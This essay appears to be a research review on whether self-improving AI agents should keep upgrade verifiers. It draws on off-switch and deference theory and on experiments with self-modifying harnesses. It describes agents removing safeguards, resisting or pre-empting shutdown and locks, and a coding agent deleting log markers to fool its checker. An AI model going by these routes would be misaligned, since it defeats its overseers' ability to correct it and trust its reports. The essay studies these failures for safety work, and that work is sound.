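For an agent deciding whether to keep its verifier, this disagreement matters less than it might seem. The later self may well be at fault if it changes its mind without good reason. But an earlier self that can't rule this out still has to decide what to do about it, and it gains nothing by pretending that its later beliefs will be sound. It can also avoid paying twice by choosing a lock that its later self can't open.

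### For itself, for its successors, and as a policy

An agent may want a verifier for its own next decision but not for its successors, or the other way round. It may also want to follow the verifier as a general policy even when it would rather make an exception.

Rescorla and Roush both reject the principle that an agent should trust the opinion it holds right now, which Rescorla calls Self-Respect. Under Roush's rule for matching confidence to accuracy, an agent that is 99.9% confident in an upgrade, but is right only 98.9% of the time when it is this confident, should lower its confidence to 98.9%. It then has a reason to want the verifier's verdict on that upgrade, and it will obey a rejection willingly, so it doesn't need a lock.

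When the agent designs a successor, it has to estimate the successor's reliability as well. An agent with p = 0.999 would do better without a verifier on its next proposal. But if it expects its successor, a new and untested design, to have p = 0.99, it should build a verifier into the successor. An agent with p = 0.99 might want to leave the verifier out of a successor it expects to be far more reliable, but it formed that expectation using the reasoning it doubts.

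A verifier in the successor will protect later generations only if the successor keeps it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement mechanism may relax the criteria for accepting changes, so guarantees about one version need to be checked again once the next version chooses its own successors. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that controls which changes it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while making later correction less effective. A successor could therefore pass every performance test and still be about to remove its verifier.

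A test of how well successors judge upgrades would give the two later selves in the example the same score, because both catch the same 90 unsound upgrades and miss the same 10. They differ only in how reliable they believe themselves to be, so an agent that wants its successors to keep the verifier has to test that belief too. The theorems on trust don't yet help much with this. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of estimates, and leaves open what happens when the successor reasons for itself.

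The agent chooses a policy by considering every situation in which the policy would apply. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A being that can perfectly predict what people will do tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

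An agent that keeps its verifier as a policy obeys a rejection even when overriding looks better at that moment because, as in the corrupted-hardware argument, a corrupted version of the agent would use the same exception to override. The agent's earlier self calculates that a policy of "override whenever I am 99.9% confident" is worth adopting only if that confidence is justified more than about 40% of the time it occurs.

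A policy can also be too rigid. UDT agents judge a policy by their original beliefs, and Demski and colleagues concede that the early beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power can be almost anything. An agent that locked its verifier in permanently at the start would be relying on an estimate of its own reliability made when it had the least evidence. If it put p at 0.989 and the true figure was 0.999, it would lose about 0.6 on every later proposal by keeping the verifier. It could instead include a condition for removing the verifier in the policy, such as an outside judge finding about 430 convincing proposals in a row to be good. A corrupted later self couldn't meet that condition just by being confident.

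## Whether the preference survives growing confidence

An agent that keeps its verifier only because it doubts itself will want the verifier less as its doubt shrinks. In the running example, the agent wants the verifier when it estimates p at 0.99, but once its estimate rises to 0.999, it expects to lose 0.6 per proposal by keeping it. An agent that really has become that reliable is right, by its own goals, to drop the verifier, but a corrupted agent that has merely become confident will also drop it, for reasons that look the same to it.

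### What a veto is worth as uncertainty shrinks

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It can immediately take an action whose utility to the human is U, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

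If the human always stops harmful actions and allows the rest, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the most the robot can expect is max(E[U], 0). The human's veto is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The veto's value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. But it shrinks quickly as the robot grows more confident. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The veto is worth about 0.083 if the standard deviation is 1, 0.004 if it is 0.5, and only 0.000002 if it is 0.25. At that point the robot still has no reason to remove a perfect veto, but even a tiny benefit from removing it would outweigh the veto's value.

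With an imperfect veto, the robot can come out behind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the veto is worth

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term measures how well the human's decisions track U, weighted by the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. As σ shrinks, the first term disappears but the second may not.

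Suppose the human stops every harmful action but also stops some good ones at random. If the robot's estimate of an action's value has a mean and standard deviation of 1, it should accept the veto as long as the human stops no more than 7.7% of good actions. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.4%. The running example's verifier rejects 70% of good upgrades. With the mean still at 1, the robot should accept a loss that large only if the standard deviation is about 7 or more. An agent's uncertainty about an upgrade can easily be that large when a bad one loses 100. In the running example, the standard deviation of an upgrade's value is about 10 at p = 0.99, but it falls to about 3 at p = 0.999.

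A designer might try to keep the agent doubtful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot less certain than its evidence warranted, it had more reason to wait for the human but produced less value, and value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. With the verifier, exaggerated doubt reduces value by at most 0.7 per proposal. A bigger problem is that an agent able to examine its own reasoning might notice that the evidence doesn't support its doubt, and correct it.

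In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. This is an improvement if the robot's model of the human is accurate, because people sometimes give bad orders. But a robot whose model left out something the human cared about became overconfident and disobeyed too often. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient.

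They also found that a robot using one common method of estimation should almost always obey its first order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should default to obeying. Similarly, a self-modifying agent could treat it as a warning sign when the verifier rejects far more proposals than the agent's own estimates predict.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's argument, known as fully updated deference, is that an agent may fail to defer even while it is uncertain about its goals, because it can plan to resolve that uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.

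The AI can infer that people probably don't want blue paperclips. If it can't tell which of its other two theories is right, letting people take over may look better than guessing. But it could also resist being switched off, find out which theory is right, and act on it. By its own estimate, that is the best plan. If people want none of the three, the AI will never discover this, however much it learns, because it started with only three theories.

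Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged the gap. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell objects that the AI in the example could be so sure of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. He argues that an AI with broad initial beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and learn gradually. Even if those beliefs excluded the exact truth, a close enough approximation would give people nearly everything they wanted. Russell adds that "keep observing" is itself an action people might object to. Unless the AI is sure that observing is harmless,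 it has the usual reason to let them veto it.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop deferring without being certain, as long as it expects that no further evidence would be worth collecting, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also believes that every learning rule people know how to write would lead an AI to goals far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

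This seems a real possibility for a self-modifying agent even if its designers gave it suitably broad beliefs, because an unsound upgrade could remove the correct hypothesis. The damaged successor would then be like the AI with three theories, and more evidence would increase its confidence without correcting its error.

An agent has less reason to remove a verifier early than to disable an off switch. Once people switch an AI off, it can't resume its plans by itself, but an agent whose upgrade is rejected keeps running as before and can study its own reliability and reconsider the verifier later. Suppose the agent expects 100 proposals at p = 0.99, after which a better proposer will raise p to 0.999 for another 1,000. If the proposals are separate decisions whose gains and losses add up, removing the verifier now is worth 898, removing it after the first 100 proposals is worth 929, and never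 removing it is worth 329.

So the agent prefers to wait if it can. If its designers announce they are about to lock the verifier in permanently, the choice is between 898 and 329, and the agent has a strong reason to remove the verifier first. A permanent lock can therefore create the incentive that Yudkowsky describes.

### Doubting the signal and doubting oneself

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons an uncertain agent might refuse to defer. One is that the signal may be misleading. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility from it is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first and doing what she says is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer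 is wrong, because Rob mishears her or she misjudges what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking.

If her answer is wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer while being free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So wanting information from someone is different from wanting to obey them.

The running example's verifier is wrong about 70% of good upgrades, yet an agent with p = 0.99 should still obey it. The difference lies in the stakes, since Alice loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes. But both cases support Neth's broader point that deference depends on the agent's prior beliefs. The off-switch approach was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the agent's goals correctly, but specifying its prior may be just as hard.

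*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a related result by Garber and colleagues, who showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. An agent with a weak verifier often has such private information, because it has reasons for its upgrades that the verifier can't assess.

Neth's other reason is that the agent might not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. His proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, by conditionalization. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that without that certainty, it can be rational for an agent to refuse free information.

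Ann is going to bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. If the first toss lands heads, she should think there is a two-thirds chance that the second will too. She can then make a bet that wins or loses $1, which gains 33 cents on average. But she might overreact to the first toss and make a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which loses $2 on average. If the chance that she will overreact is more than one in seven, she should prefer not to see the first toss.

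Neth proves that if an agent sees some chance of updating wrongly, and its errors are unrelated to which option is actually best, then there is a decision that free information would make worse on average. Perfect updating is computationally intractable in general, so any realistic agent should have some doubt about its own updating.

An automatic veto has an advantage over advice for an agent that doubts how well it updates its beliefs, because the veto takes effect without the agent having to interpret it. The agent would have to interpret evidence about its own reliability, and might reasonably avoid looking at some of it.

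For instance, an agent with p = 0.99 could read a report on its past judgement. It sees a 20% chance that the report will justify raising p to 0.999, in which case dropping the verifier would gain 0.6 per proposal. Otherwise the report will justify a p of about 0.988, and dropping the verifier would lose 0.53 per proposal. If the agent is certain to interpret the report correctly, reading it is worth about 0.12 per proposal. If there is more than a 28% chance that it would mistake an unfavourable report for a favourable one, it should leave the report unread or let someone else use it to decide whether to drop the verifier.

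### What a clean track record shows

The most obvious evidence of reliability is a long run of good upgrades. Suppose the agent starts with no idea how often its convincing proposals are bad, and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If n convincing proposals all turn out good, its estimate of the failure rate should be 1/(n+2), by the rule of succession. In the running example, the agent should drop its verifier once the failure rate is below about 1 in 143.7. Its estimate first gets that low after 142 good upgrades, when it is 1 in 144.

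This is far fewer than the roughly 430 needed for 95% confidence, because an expected-value calculation uses the agent's average estimate instead of a cautious upper limit. The number depends heavily on the agent's starting assumptions. Under the earlier model, in which a corrupted agent's convincing proposals are good half the time, an agent with 5% doubt could drop its verifier after two clean upgrades.

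The calculation has a more basic flaw. If the agent has adopted only the upgrades that its verifier accepted, it has seen the results of only those upgrades. Nearly all of them would have been good even if the agent's own judgement were poor. The table gives the chance of 142 clean upgrades in a row.

| Chance p that a convincing proposal is good | If the agent adopts every proposal | If it adopts only accepted ones |
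|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.00003% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 87% | 99.95% |

A clean record would be overwhelming evidence against p = 0.9 if there were no verifier, but with one, an agent with p = 0.9 is almost as likely to have a clean record as an agent with p = 0.999. If the agent starts from the same even spread of possibilities and accounts for the verifier's filtering, 142 clean results lower its estimated failure rate only to about 33%. It would need about 42,000 to get below the threshold, so an agent that drops its verifier after 142 is wrongly attributing the clean record to its own reliability.

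The agent can learn something about p from how often the verifier accepts its proposals. In the running example, the verifier should accept about 15% of proposals at p = 0.5 and 29.7% at p = 0.99, so the agent would soon find out if it were a very poor proposer. But at p = 0.999 the verifier should accept 29.97%. The agent would need more than 100,000 proposals to distinguish 29.7% from 29.97% with any confidence, and an error of 1% in its estimate of a would hide the difference.

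The agent could also count the rejected upgrades that later turn out to have proofs. This is a good way to find false rejections, but if the verifier's theory is sound, only upgrades that meet its standard can have proofs, so the agent can't tell from the count how many of the unproven upgrades were bad.

A better test would take a random sample of the proposals that convinced the agent, including rejected ones, and have an outside judge try them where a bad upgrade could do no harm. Even this test could fail if an unsound upgrade does its damage slowly or the proposer behaves well as long as the verifier is in place.

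### Four policies for changing the verifier

Since evidence of reliability is easy to misread, the agent may want to decide in advance how it will make later decisions about its verifier. A good policy should still work if a successor is corrupted, and should also allow for the possibility that the agent's early judgement was poor. To test the first requirement, suppose a corrupted successor thinks that 99.99% of its convincing proposals are good when only half are.

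If the agent decides each time whether to keep the verifier, it can correct a poor early estimate as soon as it has better evidence. But the corrupted successor will drop the verifier at its first opportunity, and its expected result per proposal will fall from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 49.5.

Freezing the verifier now prevents this, as long as the successor can't find a way around it, but it also makes early mistakes permanent. If the agent later reaches p = 0.999, it gives up 0.6 per proposal by keeping the verifier. A corrupted successor could lose far more, so a freeze is worthwhile if more than about 1.2% of the later selves that would want to drop the verifier are corrupted this badly. But the verifier could also share some of the agent's errors, and nobody can repair it after a freeze.

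An updateless agent instead does what its earlier self would have committed to, and that commitment can depend on later evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent sees practice tosses first. If the being bases its reward on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay only if it is below 10/11. If the being considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Similarly, an earlier self could commit to keeping the verifier until specified evidence arrived.

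This policy is only as good as the earlier self's beliefs, which Demski and colleagues warn can be almost anything. The essay *in defense of open minded udt* describes an agent that originally believes it has a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward agents whose general policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth but still acts to please the lizards, because its original beliefs made their world as likely as Earth. Likewise, an agent that initially gave enough weight to a world that punishes the use of verifiers would drop its verifier in every world.

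The essay considers a compromise called Eventual Learning, though it doesn't claim that rationality requires it. The agent acts on the beliefs it held at an earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. For example, at upgrade t it might decide about the verifier using its beliefs from upgrade t/2. A successor corrupted at upgrade 500 then couldn't act on its new opinion of the verifier until upgrade 1,000, which gives others time to notice the damage. But an agent that correctly learned at upgrade 200 that its p was 0.999 would also have to wait until upgrade 400, and would lose about 120 in total, the value of 120 good upgrades.

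In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one commenter argues that an agent that updates can walk into a trap, while one that refuses to update stays entrenched in its original beliefs, and that no general method avoids this trade-off. The same trade-off seems to apply to the verifier, although a designer can choose how much of each risk to take by setting the delay.

The fourth policy is to change the verifier only with the verifier's own approval. The agent submits a proposed replacement to it like any other upgrade. A corrupted successor can't remove the verifier merely by becoming confident, because the verifier would have to wrongly accept the replacement, which has a 0.1% chance per attempt in the running example. If the proposer submits 50 bad replacements over the agent's life, and the verifier's errors are independent, there is about a 5% chance that one gets through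 and then judges all later replacements.

This policy is worse at correcting poor early judgement. If the verifier's definition of expected utility leaves something out, it may reject a replacement with a better definition as a mistake. A verifier that requires proofs also runs into the Löbian obstacle if the replacement uses the same theory. Removing the verifier would be harder still, because that would require a proof covering every upgrade the agent might later adopt unchecked. In practice, the policy would allow some improvements, such as a faster proof search, and otherwise work much like a freeze. It could be combined with an outside judge who can change the verifier's criteria, as long as the agent can't choose or mislead the judge.

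Another approach is to give the agent a preference for correction that doesn't come from doubt, so that growing confidence can't weaken it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities guarantees that an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning that the agent ranks its goals and never trades a higher one for any amount of a lower one. An agent that ranked keeping the verifier above making improvements would keep it even at p = 1, where it would lose 0.7 per proposal by doing so.

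Such a preference would survive any amount of good evidence, but it might not survive an unsound upgrade, which could reorder the agent's goals just as it could damage the code that stores an earlier commitment or enforces a delay. The preference protects the agent only while the part that holds it is intact, so it would help if the verifier checked that each upgrade leaves this part unchanged. Proving this is much easier than proving that the whole upgrade is good.

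## What current self-improving systems do with their checks

Today's self-improving systems mostly rely on tests, although an agent could protect a safeguard by proving that each upgrade leaves it unchanged. Typically, a language model runs inside a harness of prompts, notes, tools and code. The model stays the same, and the agent improves by rewriting the harness and favouring versions that score well on a set of tasks.

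None of the systems described here reasons about its own soundness. Their designers choose the acceptance rule, and the agent never estimates how often its convincing proposals are bad or whether it would do better without the rule. So experiments on these systems can't show whether a self-doubting agent would keep a weak verifier, but they do measure how much improvement a strict rule prevents and what happens to safeguards that add nothing to the score.

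### Strict and greedy acceptance rules

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of the loops, the proposer only tried to delete safeguards, one at a time, to show which deletions each rule would let through. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

In one of their two test environments, an agent uses apps on behalf of several people and keeps notes of their login details. Some tasks contain a trap, because the note for the app holds somebody else's working password. The harness starts with four written safeguards:

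- Each note names its owner.
- The agent uses a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
- After logging in, the agent checks that the account belongs to the requester.
- The agent never acts with another person's login details.

Each loop ran for up to eight rounds. In each round, the verifier ran the old and new harnesses on the same 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. A greedy rule accepted the new harness if it solved more tasks. A strict rule also required the gain to pass a significance test, which a worthless change would pass at most 5% of the time.

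| | Greedy rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard deletions accepted | 48% | 4% |
| Chance of accepting a real improvement of 7.5 points | 96% | 8% |
| Chance of accepting a real improvement of 27.5 points | 100% | 91% |
| Loops that lost adequate protection | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The strict rule accepted both deletions and small improvements about a twelfth as often as the greedy rule did. If we count a small improvement as a good upgrade and a deletion as a bad one, a/b is about 2 for both rules. An agent that waited for the same number of small improvements would therefore expect to lose about as many safeguards under either rule.

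The strict rule is much more useful for large improvements. For the 27.5-point edit, a/b is about 22 under the strict rule and still about 2 under the greedy rule. These ratios are rough because the strict rule's 4% comes from two acceptances in 48 proposals. A ratio of 22 is far below the running example's 300, but a single deletion here also did far less harm than the running example's ruinous upgrade.

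Using acceptance rates estimated before the runs, So and colleagues also projected the results of longer loops. Under the strict rule, the projected chance that the harness has lost adequate protection rises from 0.3% after eight rounds to 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

### Why overlapping safeguards disappear unseen

So and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the four safeguards, counting a harness as protected if the agent misused somebody's login details in at most 5% of trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model, either of the first two safeguards was enough on its own. Deleting one of them therefore had almost no detectable effect as long as the other remained. The researchers call such a deletion "masked".

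A masked deletion reduces the harness's margin, which is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. The original harness had a margin of 2. Deletions that left it protected caused new misuse in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left it unprotected. With four trap tasks in a batch, a verifier that checks for new misuse would detect a typical masked deletion about 6% of the time. Three rules based only on task success accepted 32 masked deletions in total, and none of the 114 trap tasks in their batches showed new misuse.

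The lost margin mattered when So and colleagues changed the model. One loop had deleted every safeguard except the password match. The resulting harness led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The original harness had caused no misuse with either model.

Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner's name in each note. It misused login details in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept those names and at least one other safeguard, but in 89 of 200 runs without the names. Two safeguards were interchangeable for one model but not for the other. A self-modifying agent that replaces its underlying model could run into this problem even if its safeguards stay the same, so it should retest them after the change.

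This result comes from a weak model that solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, the same harness led to misuse in at most 5% of runs. The experiment therefore shows that hidden losses can become harmful, but not that they usually do.

### Why more testing can remove more safeguards

Chance explains most of the deletions that the greedy rule accepted, since the rule also accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing. A significance test guards against chance, but it doesn't help when deleting a safeguard really does raise the score.

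In the second environment, an agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service, and one safeguard makes it ask the owner before deleting anything. Limited to three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. For three of the models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own. The strict rule still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove it from the full set.

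A larger batch makes a verifier better at detecting small gains, including the gain from removing a safeguard that slightly lowers the agent's score. The strict test counts only the tasks on which the old and new harnesses get different results. If the new harness does better on all of these tasks, the test needs at least five of them, because a worthless change would win five out of five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Suppose a safeguard makes the agent fail one task in 20, and deleting it never causes a failure. A batch of 40 tasks has about a 5% chance of including at least five of those failures, while a batch of 120 has about a 72% chance.

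So and colleagues found this pattern when they varied how often the owner failed to answer. When the safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks but lost protection with batches of 40. When it lowered success by about 3 points, all six stayed protected with batches of 40, but five lost protection with batches of 120. The largest batches reused tasks from a pool of 60, and counting each task only once would have reversed 4 of their 10 acceptances, so the exact drop in task success at which protection fails is uncertain.

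Wu and colleagues' scheme collects more evidence for later upgrades. If the score ignores what a safeguard prevents, the extra evidence could make matters worse, because the verifier would more reliably approve the wrong change.

### What kept the safeguards in place

Adding harm tests to the greedy rule helped, but the kind of test mattered. The table covers the password environment, with six loops per rule.

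| Acceptance rule | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, rejecting any new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 extra harm tests per version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, testing with each safeguard removed | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Strict | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With DeepSeek, the 120 extra tests kept every harness protected, but five of the six ended with a margin of only 1. The fourth rule tests for lost margin directly. Before accepting a change, the verifier removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that the others still prevent harm. In the password environment, this rule didn't reduce success on ordinary tasks. In the clean-up environment, where safeguards used up scarce steps, it kept every loop protected but lowered task success by 35 percentage points compared with the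 greedy rule.

The other remedy, which So and colleagues tried in four loops, is to freeze the safety text while a language model freely rewrites the rest of the harness. Success on ordinary tasks reached 72.5%, compared with 40% for the original harness and 60% for free rewriting under the greedy rule. Four loops are too few to prove that freezing helps, but it didn't visibly reduce success. In the clean-up environment, freezing only the rule about asking the owner lowered success by 5 percentage points and kept all six loops protected.

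To freeze safety text, a designer must know which text matters for safety. One of the four loops added a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, showed a similar weakness in three runs. All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored passwords. Those two led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with Qwen3-30B, while the original harness led to none in 80.

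### Predictions that failed

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind their main claims came out as predicted. Three showed a weaker effect than predicted, though in the predicted direction, and two showed a stronger one. In the other two, a rule that tested for harm did worse than expected.

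For example, they predicted that rejecting any new harm in the batch would protect every loop in which safeguards did not overlap, but five of six loops lost protection. They also predicted that losses under the strict rule would rise steadily with the cost of a safeguard, but as the cost rose from 0 to 32 percentage points, the rule lost 0, 0, 1, 6 and then 4 of 6 loops. They attributed deletions in the password environment to chance only after a different prediction failed to replicate.

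None of these failures reverses a main claim, and the greedy and strict rules differ greatly in their results. But the failures are a good reason not to rely on the exact rates elsewhere. The study covers two environments, each with one kind of harm, and most loops proposed only deletions. It shows how acceptance rules respond to pressure on safeguards, but doesn't measure how often real systems apply that pressure.

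### Keeping the agent away from its score

A verifier can also fail because the agent interferes with the evidence the verifier uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful. It keeps a growing archive of agents, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that later changes can start from any of them. This should make false rejections less harmful, because the system can return to a promising version whose early scores were poor.

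*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which a self-improving system tried to stop a coding agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. One version of the agent made some real progress. Another got a high score by removing the markers of tool use from its log, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program relied on those markers, so it no longer detected the false claims. The designers had hidden this program from the agent, and such tricks were more frequent when they didn't.

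The agent never altered the checking program, so freezing that program would not have helped. A missing log entry looked like good behaviour. A proof-checking verifier is safer in this respect because it rejects an upgrade when the proof is missing.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system in which the improver can't edit the acceptance rule. The rule accepts a change only if an outside check finds a strict gain in correctness and the change withstands a set of attacks. The system must also be able to undo the change in one step, and at least one test must be new. Soni checked the rule's logic on all 72 input combinations in a simplified model and confirmed that the checking program caught five deliberately broken versions.

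Under this rule, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after it adopted a strategy it had proposed. The rule rejected one candidate that was less accurate and another that had only become more confident. A corrupted agent may be as confident as a sound one, so it makes sense to leave confidence out of the rule.

The result shows that an agent can improve a great deal without controlling its acceptance rule. Soni doesn't compare the frozen rule with one the agent could edit, so we don't know how much improvement, if any, was lost by freezing it. The evidence comes from one run on real hardware, and Soni acknowledges that the system's own test suite produced all the results.

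The system can tighten its safety policy automatically, but only a person can loosen it. This prevents an unsound upgrade from relaxing the policy, but it can also make false rejections accumulate, because a threshold that the system tightens too far stays there until someone corrects it.

### What freezing costs

The original Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite this procedure too. The agent's accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, and its score at designing rewards for training a robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. An agent that could not change its initial improvement procedure scored 0% and 0.213 on the same tests.

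The large apparent loss from freezing the procedure depends on how good the frozen procedure is. The agent began with an accuracy of 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of its gain came from learning the right format. When people adapted the original system's fixed procedure to these tasks, it reached 59% and 0.348, not significantly worse than the editable version. On coding problems, both systems improved by similar amounts.

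Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the test data and the underlying model fixed, partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. In a separate experiment, they let the agent change how the system chose which versions to develop further. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.532 for a human-written rule and 0.428 for random choice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Making a poor proposer editable clearly helped, but giving the agent control over this part of the selection process had no measurable benefit.

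One agent in these experiments wrote code to detect when its predictions were badly unbalanced. After finding that it was accepting 99% of papers, the agent corrected the problem, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. This is perhaps the closest any of these systems comes to doubting itself, but the agent was checking its answers for a visible fault, not estimating the chance that its reasoning was unsound.

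Progress in the hyperagent experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and evaluator stayed the same. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried letting the evaluator improve along with the agent. Their system divides the search into periods and freezes the evaluator during each one. At the end of a period, it tests new evaluators against the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. If it replaces the current evaluator, it deletes any scores that depended on the old one.

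A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy, which is set so that the true accuracy has an estimated 95% chance of being above it. Suppose the current evaluator has judged 80 of 100 examples correctly and a challenger has judged 9 of 10. The challenger has the higher raw accuracy, but its cautious estimate is about 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the current evaluator, so the current evaluator stays.

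On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system with a fixed evaluator. On a second coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%. On both benchmarks, the new system added an AI code reviewer to the ordinary software tests, so some of the gain may have come from having a reviewer at all and not from letting it change.

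The effect was larger in scientific writing, where there was no objective test of the papers. At similar cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator system's. The new system had produced one of the four reviewers. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the advantage falls from a factor of 1.78 to 1.64. No human reviewer judged the papers. For mathematical proofs, the new system's best prover had a higher average score than a prover designed by people but earned full marks less often.

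Changing the evaluator also reduced a bias toward AI-written papers that writer and reviewer may share. The fixed-evaluator system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. It was less accurate than the fixed-evaluator system's more lenient reviewer, so the reduction in bias came with some additional errors.

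The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, describes the work as preliminary. The method also depends on its frozen anchor. In their July 2026 account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that the anchor stops the evaluation from drifting but also limits it to what the known answers can measure.
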